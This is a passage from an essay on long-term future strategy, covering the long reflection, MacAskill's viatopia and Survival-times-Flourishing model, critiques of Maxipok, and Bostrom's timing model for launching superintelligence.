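Ord recommends taking time after humanity reaches safety, but he doesn't recommend slowing technology on the way there. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), an interview about his book, he said that a single decision-maker for all humanity could simply be more careful, but that in reality other countries would get ahead of any country that held back. He also thought that if the few people who worried about the long-term future argued against progress, they would waste their energy and annoy those they hoped to persuade. He wanted them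 to work on making humanity wiser instead, partly through institutions that help countries cooperate.

### What people would do in the long reflection

*Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes passages in which Ord writes that once humanity is safe, people will have time to consider which possible future would make the best use of humanity's potential. The ultimate aim is a final answer to that question, which would be the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise whatever people would agree on after ideal reflection. Ord allows that reason may never settle some disputes. People would then look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views, and he discusses deals in which groups divide the galaxies among themselves.

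Proposals for how long this should take differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guesses centuries or more. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* cites several others. Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in the 2019 research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the writer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions the same year. MacAskill spoke of ten thousand years or more in early 2018, and of perhaps a million that September in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). He compared the shorter period to the time a person might spend reflecting before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

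None of them expects everyone to stop working in order to debate. In MacAskill's account, people would already have far more technology and knowledge than we have, and would have dealt with problems such as severe poverty. Perhaps ten billion people would take part in the debate. Meanwhile they could do whatever seemed good on almost any moral view, such as becoming more intelligent, more empathetic and better at cooperating. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes him as saying they would avoid moving to the stars or trying to build civilisation "in one particular way".

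They would also avoid committing to a single method of moral inquiry. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even for someone who believes moral questions have true answers. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and give people arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people make the judgments. If AI systems took over any of the decisions, he thought they should do so gradually, over a very long time.

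This leaves open who "we" are. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time played no part. *Reading List Preview* asks whether humanity chose the Renaissance or a small group of artists and scholars made it happen. A long reflection could likewise draw mainly people who enjoy moral argument, and after a few centuries they might decide that anyone who still disagreed hadn't thought hard enough. A procedure that values reflection above everything gives little weight to people who live by tradition, faith or experience. MacAskill's ten billion participants would help only if the less reflective among them could change the result.

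The economist Robin Hanson objects to the whole idea, arguing that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few particular disasters (quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*). *Long reflection* records a similar worry, that people may have to make some of the largest irreversible decisions to become safe enough to start reflecting.

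### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of viatopia, a broader idea that covers any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, he compares viatopia to good schooling for a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. Similarly, lost travellers can climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. In both cases, people can recognise a good position without knowing the destination.

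The notes to another version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of being certain to get the best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. An outcome means the whole history of a society, so someone can hold that a wonderful world is not a near-best outcome if a dictator imposed it by force.

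In the earlier example with invented numbers, the civilisation that settled everything in its first century could expect 44% of the best possible value, so it would fall short of viatopia. The one that paused could expect about 83% and would qualify. But a civilisation with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would also barely qualify, so the 50% definition is weaker than the idea of a good-enough state, which requires a very low risk of irreversible disaster. MacAskill clearly wants low risk as well, because *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes an earlier description of his that includes it, along with a variety of moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

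Viatopia also drops the assumption that reflection must take a long time. MacAskill thinks superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly that a society might need only a short period of calendar time. Viatopia doesn't focus on a single debate either. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals, people can leave any of them, and none may impose its ideal on the others. In MacAskill's version, the best societies would win out over time because people would choose to live in them. People might then learn what makes a good life by trying things as well as by arguing.

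MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians describe an ideal society and try to build it. He objects that many ideal societies, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look awful to later generations, and that ours would probably look awful to our descendants. The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one by one, without any general picture of where society should go. Karl Popper called it piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a version of it protopianism. MacAskill compares it to climbing a hill by always stepping upward, which may not lead to the highest hill. He likes much about it, but doubts that it can cope with many huge problems at once. Solving urgent problems could mean speeding up AI to cure diseases, or slowing it down until people are better at coordinating, and the approach offers no way to choose between the two.

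To say what people should aim for instead, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used the term primary goods for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other mutually harmful competition
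- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

Most of these would also help a society that had settled on a terrible aim. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. People should keep a wide range of futures possible and want to reflect on their own values. Better arguments should win over time, decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value, and the arrangement should be hard to overthrow.

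He calls the list provisional and leaves the details for later essays. The hardest details concern conflicts between items on the list. New technology can increase both abundance and catastrophic risk. A system that nobody can overthrow preserves some possible futures by ruling out others, including those its opponents want. The list doesn't cover how to make these trade-offs, who should make them, or how people would know when to move on. It also isn't entirely neutral, because someone who thinks people live best with simple tools and few possessions has little reason to want abundance first.

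In an April 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a more definite measure. He uses "lock-out" for a commitment that keeps things open, such as the United States Constitution, at least in its ideal form. Another example would be a rule against settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might gain an advantage that latecomers could never overcome, and he thinks society isn't yet ready to decide who should own or govern space. The rule would last about 74 years, far less than the million he mentioned in 2018, and it would postpone only one decision rather than provide a complete period of reflection. He agreed with his interviewer that there is a tension in locking in an open process without locking in a result. If institutions are easy to make permanent, people could make something worse permanent as easily as they could protect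 the open process.

### When a cheap delay is worth having

Suppose the arithmetic is right and a million years out of a billion costs only 0.1% of the future. That doesn't yet give anyone a reason to wait. Let q be the share of the best possible value that civilisation could expect if it chose now, and q′ the share it could expect if it chose after a pause. Let f be the share of the future that the pause uses up, and r the chance that the pause itself leads to catastrophe. Pausing is better only if

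(1 − f)(1 − r)q′ > q.

If f is 0.1% and r is zero, q′ has to be just over 0.1% larger than q. That is a small improvement, but expecting it still requires some reason to think that people would choose better later.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, gives several reasons to take time before choosing. If people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they had done it sixty years ago, they might have taken segregation. Every earlier society made serious moral mistakes without noticing, and it would be odd if ours were the first exception. Someone who acts on the wrong moral theory could also put enormous effort into making things worse. On the total view, a future with 10^20 people who each have a welfare of 1 has a value of 10^20. On a critical-level view, a life's value is its welfare minus some threshold, so with a threshold of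 2 the same future has a value of minus 10^20.

The essay argues that the case for taking time to reflect doesn't depend on morality being objective. Someone who wants to fill a garden with beautiful things does better with some thought, even if beauty is a matter of taste. The essay also argues that anyone who doubts more reflection would help should probably want people to reflect less than they do now, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This last argument is weaker than it looks, since someone could think that reflection is very useful at first but nearly useless after a few decades. That view would support spending a few decades on the decision, but not ten thousand years.

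A simple model shows how much turns on the speed of learning. Suppose a civilisation that chose now could expect half of the best possible value. Reflection halves the shortfall at regular intervals, so the expected share rises to 75%, then 87.5%, and so on. The future lasts a billion years, and time spent pausing has no value in itself. The best moment to stop is when the next interval would cost more than it would gain. These assumptions are invented, but they give definite lengths:

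| Time to halve the shortfall | Best pause, no added risk | Best pause, added risk of one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28 years | 18 years |
| 100 years | 2,200 years | 1,200 years |
| 1,000 years | 18,000 years | 8,000 years |

Even if a pause could last a billion years without adding danger, it is best to end it after 28 years if people learn quickly enough. A pause of many thousands of years makes sense only if they learn slowly and keep learning. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will speed up reflection so much that a few years of it could achieve more than people could in a thousand. If that is right, the longest proposed pauses are far too long, and it hardly matters that a million-year delay would lose little.

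The model assumes that reflection always brings people closer to the best choice, but they could instead spend a thousand years moving towards a mistake, so q′ could be smaller than q in the formula. *Reading List Preview* points out that nobody can distinguish moral progress from mere moral change without knowing something about what better values look like. Bostrom adds the condition that values should not become corrupted on the way, which a long debate might fail to meet. Persuasive leaders, social pressure or the habits of a very safe society could change what people want for reasons unrelated to good arguments.

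A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* raises the more practical problem that long chains of reasoning become unreliable unless people check them against experience, because each step may contain an error. If each step has a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of being sound throughout. The commenter therefore thinks people should reflect while they expand, and shouldn't hold back expansion by much. The need for experience is a good objection to a reflection made up entirely of debate, but it supports expansion less clearly. Many communities could try out different ways of living on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, where others could still learn from their mistakes. These experiments would be much easier to end than one that involved sending out ships nobody could catch.

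People whose main concern is preventing terrible futures gain less from this plan than others do. The plan leaves the most important decisions to careful people who are willing to change their minds, and if such people are in charge, most of the worst outcomes have probably been avoided already. Terrible futures are more likely to come about because thoughtful people lose control before the reflection starts, and saving time for later reflection does little to prevent that. People with this concern might still support the plan, but they have strong reasons to work on particular dangers now.

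### Staying there for good

A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down". That would mean never finally settling how to live, even after eons. Society would always be on track to become a better one, which would itself be on track to become better still. The reader feared that a civilisation might leave viatopia for a future that seemed grand to the people choosing it but was narrow and poor.

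This has some appeal, because a civilisation may never be able to tell that its reflection is complete, and if it insists on certainty before it acts, it will probably wait for ever. If moral opinion hadn't changed for five hundred years, for example, that could be because people had found the truth or because they had stopped listening to anyone who disagreed.

How much value a civilisation loses by waiting depends on what it gives up in the meantime. If life in viatopia is half as good as the best life available and nobody ever moves on, the civilisation gets at most half of the possible value, well short of the 90% that MacAskill requires for a near-best future. If it also stays in the solar system for good, on the total view it loses nearly everything that Bostrom counted in 2003. But a society could keep its answers provisional and still use more resources, provided it could reverse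 what it did with them. Even in a near-best future, people might never stop revising their aims.

Some steps would remain hard to reverse, above all the settlement of distant stars. A civilisation could take those steps with 1% of the resources within reach, acting on its best current view, and leave the rest alone. If that view turned out to be worthless, the civilisation would lose about 1% of what it could have had, as long as the settlers couldn't go on to take the other 99%.

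## Improve the whole trajectory from the start

A civilisation could avoid every catastrophe, take its time, and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have achieved. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill compares that failure with the failure to survive by modelling the expected value of the future as the product of Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). Surviving is the probability that civilisation gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if civilisation gets through, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

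### How much each failure costs

In his example, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. If people removed all existential risk this century and changed nothing else, it would be worth 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If they left the risk alone but made sure a surviving civilisation did as well as it could, the future would be worth 80%. That gain of 72 points is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the existential risk.

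These results depend on guesses for S and F. The ratio between the gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S). Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, calculates this ratio for several other pairs of values. The last row below adds the view of someone who doubts that civilisation will survive but expects the future to go well if it does.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future given survival | Ratio |
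|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

The figures also compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. A project that removed a tenth of the existential risk in MacAskill's example would gain 0.2 points. A project to improve the quality of the future would match that gain by raising F from 10% to 10.25%. Ord would call this increase an enhancement, and it has to last to be worth this much.

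Forethought adds a reason why preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than the model suggests. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. Someone who learns they have just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% sure that they live in the badly run world, and should expect a future worth only 1.9% of the best. Removing all the risk would then gain 0.38 points instead of 2. But a higher risk could also be a sign that a better future is possible. If AI can achieve far more with a given amount of computing than people realise, it is more dangerous, but it could also lead to better futures.

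Survival also has more natural supporters than flourishing. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what its citizens will pay to reduce their risk of dying. At that rate, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people put distant galaxies to good use. Forethought guesses that flourishing is roughly 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected.

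Multiplying those guesses would favour work on flourishing by a factor of at least 1,000, unless such work were much less likely to succeed. MacAskill claims only that the two priorities are comparable, and he considers tractability the strongest argument against his view.

There are good reasons for that doubt. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without asking anyone's permission, but rules about who owns space need governments to agree. People who would lose out from a better future may oppose it, as the owners of digital minds might oppose giving those minds rights. Some decisions are so far off that early work on them may prove irrelevant. And if superintelligence arrives within a few years, a new field of research may not have time to achieve anything. Forethought replies that so few people have tried to solve these problems that nobody should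 be confident they are intractable. That is a better argument for doing some research than for adopting any particular policy.

### When safety makes the future worse

Sometimes people have to choose between the two aims. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi give an example in which small terrorist groups have become able to make a biological weapon that would kill everyone. If countries form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from such weapons this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

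To separate the two effects of an action x, MacAskill and Assadi compare it with a baseline b. Let Px be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Kx the expected value of the future if they take it and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action's total impact is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

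The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The baseline is a world of separate governments, which has a 99% chance of surviving and a future worth 100 if it does. The world government would be certain to survive, but its future would be worth only 95. Forming it has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100, or +1, and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The total is −4, the difference between 95 and the baseline's expected value of 99. Under Maxipok, forming it is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Forming it would be right only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

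The example depends on the loss being permanent. If the world government dissolved after a century, a million-year future would lose about 0.0005% of its value instead of 5%, and forming the government would clearly be worthwhile. So the first question about a proposal like this is whether people could undo it later.

### All-or-nothing futures

One odd case doesn't make Maxipok a bad guide. MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise version, the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Given some modest further assumptions, this would follow from what they call Dichotomy, the claim that every likely future is either nearly worthless or extremely good and that nothing people do could produce anything in between. Bostrom himself made a similar point, writing that the idea of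 existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in value.

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that decent civilisations may all drift towards the best way of living. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might then be good enough to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled everything might discover what is good and not care. If moral knowledge tends to change people's motives, the dictator could avoid acquiring it to keep their existing preferences.

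Extreme wealth further supports the idea of a drift towards the good. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the dollars they spend on themselves, plus one millionth of the dollars they spend on doing good. They will spend their first million on themselves and everything after that on doing good. If they have a billion dollars, they will spend 99.9% of it on doing good, even though they care about it very little. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, they might spend most of their resources on doing good even if they are only weakly altruistic.

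But money also fails to satisfy some desires other than altruism. Someone could want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to build endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. Current giving isn't encouraging either. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

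Dichotomy might also be true if there is a limit to how good things can get. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy and free lives, with no war, little suffering and a flourishing natural world. Hardly anyone would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If such a world is already close to the limit, most civilisations that survive and prosper may get close as well.

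This intuition is surprisingly hard to turn into a consistent theory. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill try several versions in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best, and fussy if only a narrow range would be. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, other civilisations may already have created most of that value. Humanity's contribution would then be so small relative to the total that value would rise almost in proportion to what we add, so twice as many good lives would still be about twice as good.

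The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Much then depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose it adds up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, and that one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the upper limit, while one star system of equally bad lives gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled all but one of the 10^22 reachable star systems with happy lives, and the last with miserable ones, would then achieve less than half the best possible value. On such a theory, a future must prevent almost all suffering to come close to the best possible value.

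Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this and does give an easygoing view, but it also has a strange result. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future with no overall value into a mostly great one.

Badness also seems unlikely to have a limit, since making a hell ten times larger seems to make it much worse. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst feasible future could be over 10^22 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. If the chance of that future were more than about one in 10^22, survival would then have negative expected value, and an argument meant to defend Maxipok would instead favour extinction.

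The remaining support for Dichotomy is the possibility that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. Futures that missed it would then all be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi first argue that this can't be shown by comparing the best use with every physically possible one. Almost every way of arranging metal fails to make a car, but car factories make cars because people are trying to. The comparison should therefore be with what future people are likely to do, which is much harder to guess than what is physically possible.

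The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimulus, and some findings suggest that pleasure does too.

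MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. If you prefer the ten good years, you are assuming that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had. But we may be bad at imagining that experience, and minds very different from ours may be capable of much better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little anyone knows about such minds.

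### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if one use of resources is far better than all the others, only some groups may choose it. If those groups control 30% of the galaxies and everyone else achieves almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. Raising that share to 31% would be an enormous improvement, and it wouldn't involve preventing a catastrophe.

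The strength of this objection depends on the number of groups. With three or four large groups, the total share of resources used well could be almost anything. With 10,000 equal groups, each with an independent 10% chance of using its resources well, the total would nearly always be between 9% and 11%. People could still shift that range by changing each group's chance of choosing well, so extinction before the division would not be the only thing that could make much difference.

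MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely, and otherwise expects futures to be spread evenly from worthless to excellent, should expect a fair number of intermediate futures. A defender of Dichotomy might reply that more is at stake if it is true, so people should act as though it were.

But the same reasoning favours ever more extreme views. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the best use of resources is 10 times as good as ordinary uses, 9% confident that it is 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% confident that it is 100,000 times as good. Multiplying each confidence by its stakes gives 9, 90 and 900. The least likely of the three views has the most influence, and an even less likely one could have more. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method, although there is no agreed replacement.

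Part of the dispute over Maxipok is about what counts as a catastrophe. An F of 10% could mean that every surviving civilisation achieves about 10% of the best feasible value, or that one in ten achieves nearly all of it and the rest almost none. In the second case Dichotomy is true, and the failures are existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition, because each permanently wastes most of humanity's potential. Someone who followed Maxipok would then work on much the same problems as MacAskill. Even in the first case, a permanent loss of 90% looks drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

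Defenders of Maxipok can also object that MacAskill and Assadi criticise a stricter principle than Bostrom proposed. He offered a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether people who use it make better decisions than they would with other simple rules. Maxipok could pass that test even if Dichotomy is false. It might be enough that most harmful changes that are likely to become permanent destroy nearly all of the future's value. Rival governments can also agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on what it should become, which makes survival an easier goal to share. The world government that reduces the future's value by 5% is still an exception to the rule, but nobody has shown how common such exceptions are.

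### Whether a decent civilisation would get there unaided

The case for working on flourishing still depends on F being low, and most people would intuitively put it much higher. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, then a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people would take that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

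They argue that a single mistake could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. A society might treat digital minds as property, for example, or give them votes and soon leave humans with almost no say. It might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who know and do nothing, when knowledge and friendship matter too, or sacrifice happiness for knowledge and friendship when only happiness matters. The people living in such a society might not notice that anything was wrong. If value grows in proportion to scale, even a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value that was possible.

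*No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. About one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the value of the best feasible future, the average future achieves about 6.5% of that value, and only about one in 65 achieves at least half.

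This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A civilisation wise enough to get population ethics right is probably also more likely to treat digital minds well. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth one sixth, more than five times the earlier figure. If the model averaged the factors instead of multiplying them, it would be worth a half. The model illustrates how a world with one serious flaw could lose most of its value, but it provides no evidence that the real future is like this.

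Moral uncertainty could also raise the estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally among three views. On two of them, common-sense utopia is worth 80% as much as the best feasible future, and on the third it is worth 0.01% as much. The average is 53%, so common-sense utopia would count as mostly great. Other ways of comparing the views give the third more weight, which lowers the figure.

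People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it well. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people would come to understand what is good and want to bring it about. Nearly everyone already values health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, but agreement may end once people have plenty of both and must decide what to use them for. Similarly, two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will put them far apart.

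Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people will agree in the end. Some of it came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Other progress came from people who demanded better treatment for themselves. Farmed chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

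Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have answers that are true whatever anyone thinks. If such answers exist, they may be so strange that people who learned them still wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values and different ways of reflecting have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions. Either way, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect no general agreement on the details of the best future, and they put more hope in trade.

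### Trading with people who want something else

Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority of total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion galaxies to the minority. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. People who want the same resources can sometimes combine their aims, for instance by creating beings who are both blissful and wise.

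Trade works less well between people whose goals are superficially similar. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a good bargain with someone who mainly wants to preserve rocky planets. If the best moral view values every additional galaxy as much as the last, its supporters will compete with everyone else whose desires have no limit, including collectors and temple builders.

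People also fail to pay for things that everyone would value. For example, a million people might each value a dollar of their own luxuries at 1 and a dollar spent on a shared moral goal at 0.001. Acting alone, each would buy luxuries. If they all gave a dollar to the shared goal, each would get 1,000 instead of 1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that helping people coordinate like this could matter a great deal for the long-run future. It tentatively favours spreading power widely, so that more people can gain from cooperating. In this example, a person who held all the power would have nobody to cooperate with and would spend everything on luxuries.

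Threats could ruin the gains from trade. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture a great many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Giving in rewards whoever made the threat, but refusing may lead to the torture. If bad things matter 100 times as much as good things of the same size, using 1% of all resources to carry out such threats would cancel the value of the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, which leaves a large gap in the argument for trade. They also say researchers publish little on the subject, partly because learning about it might encourage people to make threats.

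After weighing all this, they put F at 5–10%. MacAskill had put it below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and raised it towards 10% after hearing some of these arguments. With S at 80%, moving F from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio between the two problems from 396 to 36. Since arguments alone changed his estimate this much, it should probably change again.

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that pessimism about agreement gives one person little reason to grab power. If nobody else will ever share your values, the future is nearly worthless to you unless you control it, but one person could gain very little this way. Someone who increased their share of the world's power a hundredfold from a billionth would gain only about one part in a million of what they could achieve with all of it. If many people would eventually agree on what is good, much more of the best future is within reach,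 and that person could probably achieve more by spending a lifetime improving F. The calculation is much less reassuring for a head of state, who starts with far more than a billionth of the power.

### What people could change now

Katja Grace argued in a 2024 post for AI Impacts that early choices could matter a great deal even if extinction were impossible. The AI systems people build now will shape the next ones, and a world whose first human-level AI was a copy of a human brain might develop very differently from one that began with language models. People who want maximum speed are choosing the first future they can reach, when a little care might lead to a much better one. In a million-year future, a ten-year delay loses at most about 0.001% of the value. In MacAskill's example, raising F from 10% to 10.0001% would make up for that loss, but it is hard to know which kinds of care would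 do that.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) collects MacAskill's suggestions. He warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful. Several would postpone lock-in. Governments could delay large-scale settlement of space, stop anyone from using AI to seize permanent power, and slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Slowing it would be hard because each country would worry that another was secretly going faster. Leaders who are already powerful might still prefer a slower pace to gambling on a new world order.

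Where people can't avoid a large commitment, they could make it temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A time limit would also have prevented most of the harm from the world government in the earlier example, if the government had obeyed it.

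We may need rules for space before anyone is ready to write good ones. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that seized enough of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new laws or treaties that would make travel or ownership beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a clause might pass without much opposition because so few people are thinking about the issue.

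He also wants better ways of making decisions together. Most democracies ask voters to name one candidate, which reveals very little about what they want. Approval voting lets people support every candidate they find acceptable, and sortition has a random sample of citizens study a question and decide it. AI advisers could help voters and politicians understand the issues, if people had good reason to trust them. In the five-factor model, improving every factor by 10% would make the future about 61% better, so general improvements like these could be worth more than a large success on a single issue.

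*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that an event deserves attention if the decisions surrounding it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If the chance of survival is 80%, a 0.1% gain is as good as raising that chance to 80.08%. Few people could say confidently whether a space treaty would meet this threshold.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the overall argument surprisingly robust but argues that it overstates how well people can predict the effects of their actions. A space treaty written now could be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence. Protecting democracy could also backfire if the democracies then settled space immediately. An expiry date would help with a bad treaty, but it wouldn't help once settlers had left.

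Not knowing which actions will help is also a problem for people who concentrate on survival. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that slowing AI development might reduce existential risk, but so might pressing ahead to let careful developers reach advanced AI first. Extinction would at least be easy to recognise, whereas someone trying to raise F from 10% to 11% might never find out whether they had succeeded.

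Much of this steering would be unnecessary if humanity later reflected well. Suppose people reflect thoroughly, get almost everything right, and use 60% of all resources according to their conclusions, while the other 40% achieves almost nothing. The future is then worth about 60% of the best possible future. Nearly all of its value depends on whether this reflection happens and what share of resources people use according to its conclusions. Someone who expects such reflection has little reason to work out now exactly which rights digital minds should have, because the people doing it later would know far more.

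MacAskill accepts much of this, since viatopia is meant to let later people choose well. He also thinks it is safer to give AI systems a good method of moral inquiry than a fixed set of values, because a system with a slightly wrong method may correct it, while one with slightly wrong values will tend to preserve them. But earlier decisions affect who takes part in the reflection. If the law treats digital minds as property when the reflection begins, their owners will have a say but the digital minds may not.

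People might also ignore what the process concludes. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead, but they will probably still buy the present. If people would treat galaxies the same way, they should agree on how much to set aside before anyone owns them.

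## Keep moving, for people now alive and to leave danger behind

Some people favour speed because they care most about those now alive. A ten-year delay is almost nothing in a million-year future, but it may be the rest of an eighty-year-old's life. Others favour speed for the sake of the far future, because they think civilisation is in a dangerous condition and should get out of it quickly. Someone can accept either argument without the other.

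### What speed is worth to people alive today

The most detailed argument of the first kind is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, deliberately counting only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill them.

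On average, people alive today have about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence led to medicine that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, against 40 if nobody ever launches it. Launching gives them longer lives on average as long as x is below 97%. The limit is high because the assumed gain is large. If the medicine only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

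People can also wait for the technology to become safer. In Bostrom's baseline model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. If the risk starts at p and falls by a share s each year, launching after t years gives a life expectancy of

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400e^(−t/40)(1 − p(1 − s)^t).

The first term is the time people live while waiting, and the second is what they can expect from the launch, allowing for those who die before it. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%, during which about a fifth of the people now alive would die. The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting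 achieves little.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table gives the best waiting time for several starting risks and rates of progress.

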